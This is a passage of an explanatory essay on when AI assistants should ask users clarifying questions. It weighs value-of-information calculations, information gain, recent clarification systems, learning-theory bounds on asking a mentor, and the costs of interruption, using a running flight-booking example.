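The two answers are equally likely, so the expected loss after asking is the average of 3.04 and 2.78, or 2.91. The question is now worth only 0.59. If Alice says "time", the assistant now books the $6 flight instead of the $9 one, because her answer might be wrong.

The value of asking falls quickly as answers become less reliable, from 1.06 at 90% reliability to 0.31 at 70%. Below about 59% it is zero, because the assistant would book the $2 flight whatever Alice said.

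The assistant will never estimate the value of information as negative, because it can always ignore the answer. But the actual value can be negative if the assistant misjudges how reliable the answer is. Suppose Alice's answers are right 60% of the time and the assistant treats them as certain. It will always book one of the extreme flights, for an expected loss of 4.36, compared with 3.5 if it hadn't asked. Treating her answers as certain is worse than not asking whenever they are right less than about 73% of the time.

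*The Value of Knowledge* notes that the standard analysis seems to assume that people learn their evidence with certainty. The assistant can get around this by treating Alice's answer as another preference signal with its own human model. The assistant is then certain that she said "time", but not that time matters more to her. If it might also have misheard her, it can use Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes's rule, which allows an observation to make something highly probable but not certain.

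Even a perfect answer has no value if it can't change the booking. For example, the assistant has no reason to ask while the fifth flight ($1.50 and 1.5 hours) is on sale, because that flight is the best choice under both weights.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's software, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

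Horvitz gives each of these options one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, asking is worth 0.9 or 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 or 1. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utilities are

$$\text{act: } p, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.8 + 0.1p, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 1 - 0.8p$$

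Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 22%, asking is best between 22% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. These thresholds depend on the utilities. If an unwanted calendar were only a minor nuisance, worth 0.5 instead of 0, LookOut should act once *p* passed 75%.

LookOut could also help without guessing or asking. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, Alice's assistant could fill in her passenger details and show the fastest and cheapest flights side by side. She would still have to choose, but the assistant would have saved her some work.

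### Simpler rules

Designers often use a fixed confidence threshold instead, such as asking whenever the system is less than 90% sure what the user wants. Horvitz let users set LookOut's thresholds, but he noted that any threshold implies a set of utilities. In the flight example, if the assistant is at least 90% sure of one weight and books the flight that suits it, a perfect answer is worth 6.4 times the probability that the assistant is wrong, or 0.64 at 90% confidence. The 90% threshold is therefore right for these flights only if the burden of asking is also 0.64.

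Another simple rule is to ask at every conflict. The table compares both rules with using the value of information to decide when to ask, assuming that each question reduces the outcome's value by 0.5 and that Alice's answers are always right.

| Situation | Value of asking | Value exceeds cost? | Below 90% confidence? | Signals conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four flights, each weight 50% likely | 1.7 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
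| Same, with the fifth flight on sale | 0 | Don't ask | Ask | Ask |
| Original flights, 95% sure that *w* = 0.9 despite one old cheap booking | 0.32 | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask |
| Same, with all fares and flight times ten times larger | 3.2 | Ask | Don't ask | Ask |
| Original flights, new user with no signals, each weight 50% likely | 1.7 | Ask | Ask | Don't ask |

The confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so the assistant asks a pointless question in the second row and fails to ask an important one in the fourth. Asking at every conflict wastes Alice's time in the second and third rows. It also gives the assistant no reason to ask the new user, whose preferences are just as uncertain but who hasn't given it two signals to compare.

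### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

A more sophisticated approach is to choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one that is expected to reduce the system's uncertainty most. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have an entropy of 3 bits.

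Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of eight meals Alice likes best, and considers them equally likely. Asking about meals would give it 3 bits of information, while asking about time and money would give it only 1, so an assistant that maximised information gain would ask about meals. But none of the four flights serves food, so that question is worth nothing for this booking, while the question about time and money is worth 1.7.

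Restricting the assistant to relevant topics doesn't fully solve the problem. If it knew that *w* was one of eight equally likely values between 0.8 and 0.95, asking for the exact value would also yield 3 bits. The $9 flight is best for all eight, so the answer wouldn't change which flight it picks.

Information gain is a sensible measure when the task is only to identify something. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is a special case of the value of information in which the only reward is for being certain of the truth. Information gain may also help when a system doesn't know what decisions it will face later. For example, Alice's favourite meal could matter on her next trip, and a calculation that covers only today's booking leaves that out.

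Researchers still use information gain, sometimes tied to the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but its agent should ask only if the answer is also expected to improve the agent's tool use. This condition would rule out the question about meals.

### The first system: games, flights and shopping

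*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate the quantities in the calculation. At each turn, the model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and predicts how someone who wanted each of them would answer several possible questions. It then estimates how each answer would change its probabilities and the expected result of acting. The system asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. The method needs no extra training.

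They tested the system on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, it had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 conditions, for a reward of 10. In a flight task, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, it had to buy a product after the researchers removed details from the instructions.

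The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with the average number of questions in brackets. The value-of-information results use a penalty of 0.01 per question.

| Method | Animals | Diagnoses | Flight reward | Shopping score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% (0) | 6% (0) | 0.17 (0) | 0.54 (0) |
| Model told to ask when needed | 68% (17.8) | 53% (6.3) | 0.20 (0.6) | 0.57 (0.9) |
| Confidence threshold of 90% | 59% (8.5) | 65% (6.5) | 0.24 (2.8) | 0.63 (3.0) |
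| Largest fixed number of questions | 87% (20) | 78% (10) | 0.36 (4) | 0.63 (4) |
| Value of information | 76% (11.8) | 78% (8.1) | 0.36 (1.5) | 0.63 (3.0) |

The benefit was clearest in the flight task, where the system did as well with an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four. In the shopping task, it did no better than the confidence threshold and asked just as many questions.

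In one pair of conversations, the stakes affected how long the system kept asking questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, although it was only 55% confident. A 90% threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In the medical task, its confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but its diagnosis was wrong. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct answer in the animal game, the system kept asking and had the right diagnosis by question 13.

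Dong and colleagues say that their value-of-information method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, but in their tables it is behind in at least five. Three of the gaps are small. For example, with 0.01 deducted per question in the combined animal and medical game, the method scored 14.14, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. The other two gaps occur with Gemini when the deduction is high. At 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0.

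That last result suggests that Gemini's estimates were wrong. A system should ask only when it estimates that the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks, so with accurate estimates it shouldn't do worse on average than a system that never asks. Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

### The second system: REVOIR

REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a similar calculation but also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake after the system acts. Most earlier methods assumed that the conversation ended once the system acted.

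Acting first can be better than asking when the user can correct the result. Suppose all of Alice's fares are refundable and she always reads her confirmations. If the assistant books the $9 flight, she'll accept it half the time and otherwise tell it to book the $1 flight. She ends up with the right flight, as she would if the assistant had asked, but she has to reply only half the time instead of every time. If a correction takes as much effort as an answer, acting first halves her expected effort. The $2 compromise is no longer a good choice here, because she would always want to change it.

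The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions. A language model judged how well each final answer matched what the user had meant, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the first answer was final. In the other, the user could correct it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
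|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until confident enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, less cost | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Model prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could correct it, while the other question-asking methods in the table asked more. Its advantage was mainly efficiency, since the prompted model scored slightly higher in both versions but took more of the user's time. All the scores also fall within a narrow range, since a model that saw the correct answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619.

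For another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately often worked better than any of the methods that asked questions. The model covered several interpretations in one answer, for example by listing the actors from four versions of the film, and the judge didn't penalise long answers. This can be a good alternative to asking when the user only wants information, but it doesn't work when the assistant has to pick one option, such as which of the four flights to book for Alice.

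In the second test, a robot in a simulated kitchen prepared breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied. The table shows results for users whose preferences weren't among the examples given to REVOIR or used to train the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
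|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model prompted to reason, then ask or act | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples, beliefs about whole sets of preferences | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples, beliefs about each preference separately | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users, separate beliefs | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
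| Model told the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied more preferences than always asking did, while asking about a tenth as many questions. Its highest reported score, 58.8%, is less informative because it comes from users whose full preference profiles were among the examples in the prompt.

The rows without examples show how much the results depend on the system's beliefs. REVOIR did no better than the prompted model when it tracked whole sets of preferences, but it satisfied about 15 percentage points more when it tracked each preference separately. The rule for asking doesn't explain this difference, because both versions used the same rule and asked roughly the same number of questions.

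REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. The researchers set a penalty of 0.0005 per question, so a question was worth asking only if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points. Yet REVOIR usually stopped after two questions, leaving the share well below the 65.5% that was possible. One likely reason is that it looks only one question ahead, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge.

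An assistant that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only in combination. If Alice's answers were right 58% of the time, one answer would never change the booking and so would be worth nothing. But two independent answers of "time" would make the assistant about 66% sure that *w* was 0.9, enough to switch to the $6 flight, so asking both questions is worth about 0.1.

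### Simulated users

Language models played the users in all of REVOIR's tests. The only human check was on the factual questions, where nine people at the researchers' university read recorded conversations. In 72 of 89 cases, they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten cases where people accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that a simulated user would correct, which would make acting first riskier than the tests suggest.

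Dong and colleagues report no human participants and don't clearly explain who or what answered their system's questions. Their system chose from prepared questions with a fixed set of answers, which makes the calculation easier than in an open conversation.

Simulated users can also be unusually cooperative. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains language models to ask questions using a form of information gain. It instructs its simulated user to answer only the detail in question, in fewer than 20 words. If the assistant asks something vague, the simulated user tells it to be specific. Alice might instead reply that she is in a hurry but also short of money, which would leave the assistant with the same conflict.

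### When the beliefs are in doubt

The main objection to using the value of information in a conflict is that the calculation relies on beliefs and models of humans that the conflict gives reason to doubt. For example, an assistant that multiplied Alice's two precise signals together and then followed the rule would value the question at only 0.002, so it wouldn't ask.

*Value of information four examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that decision analysis usually assumes a "small world", where the model is complete and unbiased. Someone who knew about a bias would correct the model for it. But when Alice's signals conflict, the assistant may know that something is wrong without knowing what.

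This is the case for treating conflict as a separate trigger that makes the assistant ask even when its calculation favors not asking. A trigger doesn't depend on the belief that may be wrong. It also limits the damage, since an unnecessary question takes a minute of Alice's time, while failing to ask a necessary one could do her much more harm. If the human models have failed with probability *m*, and a question would then be worth 1.7, asking is worthwhile when 1.7*m* exceeds the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.1, *m* only has to be above about 6%.

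But that argument is a value-of-information calculation that includes the assistant's doubt about its models. Defenders of the standard rule can therefore reply that the assistant needs a broader belief instead of a separate trigger for asking.

Suppose the assistant allows a 10% chance that each signal is uninformative about *w*, perhaps because Alice misspoke or because the bookings came from the budget-only site. If it has no prior view about *w*, it now assigns a 47% chance to only her statement being informative, 47% to only her bookings being informative, and 5% to neither. The chance that both are informative is negligible. Booking the $2 flight still has an expected loss of 3.5, but asking is now worth about 1.6 instead of 0.002. The exact amount of doubt hardly matters. Even with a one-in-a-million chance that each signal is uninformative, asking would be worth about 1.7, because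 two accurate signals are far less likely than that to be this far apart.

This reply works when the assistant can list the ways in which its models might fail. It is weaker when the truth is something the assistant hasn't considered. If Alice would rather take the train, asking about *w* won't reveal that. An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might, but the assistant can't calculate the value of asking it because it can't predict the answers. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about choosing a career, where finding the options can be harder than choosing between them, and people can't predict very well what their research will find.

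The experiments don't settle the dispute, because they tested requests with missing details or several meanings, not conflicting signals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test REVOIR with users who sometimes gave replies that its model of users didn't account for, such as "Just go with your best guess". It coped well, in one set of tests even when up to 90% of replies were like this. But such replies are easy to recognise as uninformative, whereas a confident wrong answer is harder to detect and could do more harm.

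REVOIR's method for weighing interpretations could also hide a conflict. For the factual questions, a language model proposes up to five interpretations of what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then rescales the scores to add up to one, which can cause the same problem as it did with Alice's signals. If one interpretation scores 2 and the others score 0, the first gets a probability of 1 even though it barely fits. A designer could catch this by keeping the original scores and treating a low best score as a warning.

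The assistant could respond to such a warning by widening its belief and recalculating the value of a question before deciding whether to ask. This takes computation but none of Alice's time. If only the original four flights were on sale, it would find that a question is worth about 1.6. If the fifth flight were also on sale, it would usually find that the conflict doesn't matter and book that flight. If even the wider belief fits her signals badly and the booking is expensive or hard to undo, the assistant should ask an open question, although it can't calculate what the answer is worth.

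## How often a system would ask, and what the questions cost

Answering a question takes Alice only a minute, but doing so every day is a large burden. Suppose her assistant makes 200 decisions for her in a year, and 10 of them involve a material conflict. Its detector catches 90% of those conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190 decisions. The assistant then asks 28 questions, 19 of them unnecessary, and still misses one conflict. Most of the questions are unnecessary because decisions without a conflict are 19 times as common as those with one.

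In general, if a share ρ of *N* decisions involve a material conflict, and the detector flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{questions} = N\,[\rho h + (1-\rho) f]$$

The result depends heavily on ρ. If conflicts were as common as in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment (25%), the same detector would lead to 60 questions, only 15 of them needless.

The assistant can ask less by demanding stronger evidence of a conflict. Suppose the detector gives each decision a score, and asks when the score passes a threshold. The scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the average for conflicts 2.56 standard deviations above the average for other decisions. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives the 28 questions above, and moving it gives the other rows:

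| Conflicts caught | Needless questions | All questions | Conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77 | 87 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 34 | 44 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 28 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Raising the share of conflicts caught from 90% to 99% triples the number of questions but catches only about one more conflict. The best threshold depends on how much each caught conflict saves and on the penalty for each question. If each caught conflict saves Alice 1.7, as a perfect answer did in the flight example, the 28 questions asked at the 90% threshold save 15.3. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the penalties total 2.8, and the 90% threshold is close to the best. With a penalty of 0.5, they total 14, and using the 90% threshold is barely better than never asking. The best threshold would then catch about 68% of conflicts with about 10 questions.

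Improving the detector helps more than improving the threshold. If both error rates were halved, the detector would catch 95% of conflicts and flag 5% of other decisions, so the system would miss fewer conflicts while reducing the total to 19 questions. But designers may struggle to measure these error rates, because a missed conflict produces no question and Alice may never notice it.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

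A detector with fixed error rates would keep asking 28 questions per 200 decisions. An assistant that learns from Alice's answers should ask less often over time, and learning theorists have found conditions that guarantee this.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system, the imitator, that tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. Each model π assigns a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each action *a* after any history *h*. At each step, the imitator either acts or asks the demonstrator to choose the action, and it updates the models' probabilities only when the demonstrator chooses.

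The imitator first decides which models to take seriously. It ranks them by current probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.2 and probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it keeps the first two models and drops the third. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and performs the action with that probability. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask:

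$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top models}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

Suppose one model of Alice, based on her statement, gives a 90% probability that she would pick the fast flight and 10% that she would pick the cheap one, while a second model, based on her bookings, gives 10% and 90%. The lower probability for each flight is 10%, so the imitator picks each flight 10% of the time and asks the remaining 80%. If the second model instead gave 80% and 20%, the lower probabilities would be 80% and 10%, and the imitator would ask 10% of the time.

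The rule ignores conflicts that don't affect the action, and it also handles deliberate randomness well. If every model predicts that Alice will toss a coin to decide which sister to visit, the lowest probability for each city is 50%. So the imitator never asks, and it books each city half the time, as she would.

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the imitator asks. Let |*A*| be the number of actions, *p*\* the prior probability of the true model, and θ<sub>t</sub> the probability of asking at step *t*. Then

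$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le B, \qquad B = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{p^*} + 12\right)$$

If the probability of asking stayed at 10%, its cube would add 0.001 at every step, and the sum would eventually exceed any limit. The probability therefore has to fall towards zero in the long run, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, a probability of 1/√*t* satisfies a bound of this kind and produces about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million, so the average rate falls from 2% to 0.2%.

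The bound also limits the average rate over the first *T* steps to (*B*/*T*)<sup>1/3</sup>, but this limit is weak in practice. With four actions, a prior probability of 1% for the true model and α = 0.001, *B* is about 9.6 trillion, so the limit is above 1 and has no effect for Alice's first nine trillion decisions. A larger α would lower *B* but make the imitator more likely to drop the true model. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of the true model always staying among the top models is at least 1 − α/*p*\*, which is 90% here. Reducing α to 0.0001 would raise this minimum to 99% but make *B* a thousand times larger.

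In their toy example, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the bound allows. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, and no client left. That's 1.5% of steps, but most steps involve no client, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations. If the candidates start out equally likely, the theorem's bound for this example is around 10<sup>50</sup>, which is far too large to explain why 487 questions were enough.

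All of these results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in many settings. If every model on the list is wrong about Alice in the same way, their predictions match and the imitator doesn't ask.

### Asking to avoid catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider decisions where a single mistake may be irreparable. At each of *T* steps, an agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe at step *t*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own:

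$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that lessons carry over between similar situations:

$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the agent does in situation *x* what the mentor would do in situation *x*′, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between them.

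Their first theorem shows that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls to zero as *T* grows, then in the worst case its expected regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor avoids. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

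Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions spread evenly over them, and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 decisions and gets about half of them wrong. With *L* = 1, an average mistake has only a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe, but 450,000 such mistakes leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding it.

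The second theorem is positive, but it needs a further assumption: the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. Complexity here is the class's VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how freely a set of rules can fit arbitrary patterns of answers. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough even if an adversary picks the situations. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Let *d* be the dimension, *n* the number of features that describe a situation, *D* the largest distance between situations, and σ a number that is smaller when the situations can be more concentrated. For a suitable algorithm, the regret and the number of questions *Q<sub>T</sub>* satisfy

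$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le K\,\frac{d\,L\,\log T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] \le K\,T^{1-1/(4n+2)}\left(\frac{d\,\log T}{\sigma} + D^n\right)$$

Here *K* is a constant independent of *T*. As *T* grows, the regret and the share of decisions that involve a question both approach zero.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, follows one of them, and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor some questions at random, so that it keeps learning which policies are accurate. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar one. If the policy proposes the fastest flight to a funeral, for example, the assistant asks unless Alice has already chosen the fastest flight for a similar trip.

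The random questions alone are frequent. Their probability is *T*<sup>−1/(4n+2)</sup>, which gives:

| Features (*n*) | Random questions, 200 decisions | Random questions, 1 million decisions | Increase in *T* that halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 10% | 64 times |
| 2 | 59% | 25% | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 79% | 53% | 4.2 million times |

If only the penalty per question and the length of the task mattered, the algorithm would ask Alice about 118 random questions in 200 decisions, compared with 28 for the imperfect detector. It also requires *T* in advance. An agent with a longer task can set a lower rate of random questions from the start, but the rate doesn't fall during the task.

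The result is best read as a proof that an agent can learn safely while the share of decisions it asks about falls toward zero, which is how Plaut and colleagues present it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. The 2024 guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, who is assumed to follow a fixed policy. If Alice's preferences change or depend on how the assistant phrases its question, there is no fixed policy to learn.

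### Interruption

These theorems are about the number of questions, but one question can burden a person much more than another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three burdens: the notification interrupts the person, answering takes their time, and the task may be delayed until they reply.

These burdens are worth separating because a designer can often reduce one by increasing another. If the assistant groups Alice's 28 questions into four batches, it interrupts her four times instead of 28, but she still has 28 questions to answer, and some of them arrive later. Shorter questions take her less time to answer, but each interruption is just as disruptive.

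*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports an experiment on the effect of interruptions. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails. They each answered 12 emails without interruptions, 12 with interruptions about human resources, and 12 with interruptions about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The order of these three conditions varied between participants. A "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes by telephone or instant message, and participants had to respond at once.

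| | No interruptions | Related interruptions | Unrelated interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on emails, excluding interruptions (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked about 10% faster when someone kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this took more effort and caused more stress. Part of the speedup may be because people wrote less. The measured times also exclude the interruptions. With about ten interruptions per session, people saved around 14 seconds per interruption, so any interruption longer than that took more time than it saved.

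Related interruptions were no less stressful than unrelated ones, so the assistant shouldn't assume that a question about Alice's trip is harmless because she is already planning it. But the study is a poor guide to how much a question would burden her, because a message she can leave until lunch is very different from questions that a supervisor asks every two minutes and expects her to answer immediately.

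Even the direction of these effects is uncertain. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the opposite, that interruptions made people slower and had no effect on stress. A designer who measured only task time or only stress could therefore miss the burden. People also differ. In the email experiment, those who were more open to new experiences or had a greater need for structure finished interrupted work faster, although the two traits together explained only 14% of the variation.

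### How the value of an answer changes with time

Delay can also make an answer less useful. If the assistant has already arranged a hotel and a car around a late arrival, learning that Alice wanted the early flight helps less than it would have at the start. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer at time *t*:

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

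Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have been worth 1.7 at the start and 60% of the actions depend on it, it is now worth at most 0.68. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. If the hotel and car are refundable, the answer may keep most of its value.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, each with a detail missing from the instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally took. They compared the results with runs in which the agent had the full instructions from the start or never received the detail. For two of the three groups of tasks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

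| Missing detail | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

A "goal" detail concerns what the agent should produce, and an "input" detail concerns which data it should use. In the short tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. The paper's headline claim that goal clarification loses nearly all its value after the first 10% is based on this result. The claim doesn't hold for software repair, where agents that learned the goal at 90% still succeeded far more often than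 agents that never learned it. In the third group, simulated office work, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point, perhaps because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

The abstract also says that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The paper's results include 22 comparisons between a clarification supplied 70% or 90% of the way through and no clarification. The late clarification did better in 12, the same in four and worse in six. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the samples are small. The first row of the table covers only 18 combinations of task and model, so one more success would move a figure in that row by almost six percentage points.

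The safest conclusion is that an early answer is usually at least as good as a late one, and that how much the agent loses by waiting depends on the task. The tasks in this experiment had missing details rather than conflicting signals. A conflict about how Alice weighs time against money probably resembles a missing goal, because it affects the flight and everything planned around it. But the experiment supplied the details without counting the burden of asking for them, so it doesn't show that agents should ask at once. An early question may concern something the agent would soon have found out for itself.

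### Several agents and one person

When Alice has several agents working for her at once, a question from one delays her answers to the others. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search for that information in existing records, do other work that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also send a question, keep searching while the question is pending, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost of searches, notifications, answers and the delay to every unfinished task.

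The penalty for sending a notification affects when an agent should ask. In one example, an agent with no other work should ask at once if this penalty is up to 1.5 times the penalty for one period of delay. If it is three times as large, the agent should first wait for one search to fail, and if it is eight times as large, the agent should wait for three searches to fail.

It might seem that an agent with other work can afford to search first and ask later. Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can instead make it better to ask sooner. Suppose that a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that one search will find the information. If it doesn't, no further search will. The expected total costs are:

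| | Search first, then ask if necessary | Ask first, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

The extra work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because a search takes up time the agent could have spent on the work. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because if the person is available, the agent can finish the work while they answer. The agent should therefore switch from searching to asking. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using people's attention badly.

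The next problem is which question Alice should answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no scoring formula always gives the optimal order. Their result covers any formula that scores each question on its urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, with Alice answering the highest-scoring question first.

Their counterexample has three tasks, which could be a flight, a hotel and a birthday present for Alice's sister. The flight is the most urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in Alice's records. The hotel has a delay cost of 1, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer there. The present has a delay cost of 0.5, and only Alice knows the answer. She is always available.

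| Tasks waiting | Answer flight first | Answer hotel first | Answer present first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and hotel | **6.10** | 6.14 | – |
| Flight, hotel and present | 7.65 | **7.36** | 7.86 |

With two tasks, Alice should deal with the urgent flight while the hotel agent searches. If the present is added as a third task, she should answer the hotel question first. The flight agent will then probably find its own answer, which leaves her free for the present, whereas if she answers the flight question first, the hotel and the present will probably both still need her. A score calculated for each task separately would have to rank the flight above the hotel when there are two tasks and below it when there are three, even though nothing about the flight or the hotel has changed.

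Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly only for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. They use the pairs to calculate a penalty for sharing a person, which is how much more two tasks cost when they depend on the same person than when each has its own. Their method adds these penalties to the costs of the individual tasks and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. For example, two tasks might have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, with only Alice able to settle either. If she is available half the time, the less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so the penalty is 2.

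On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order.

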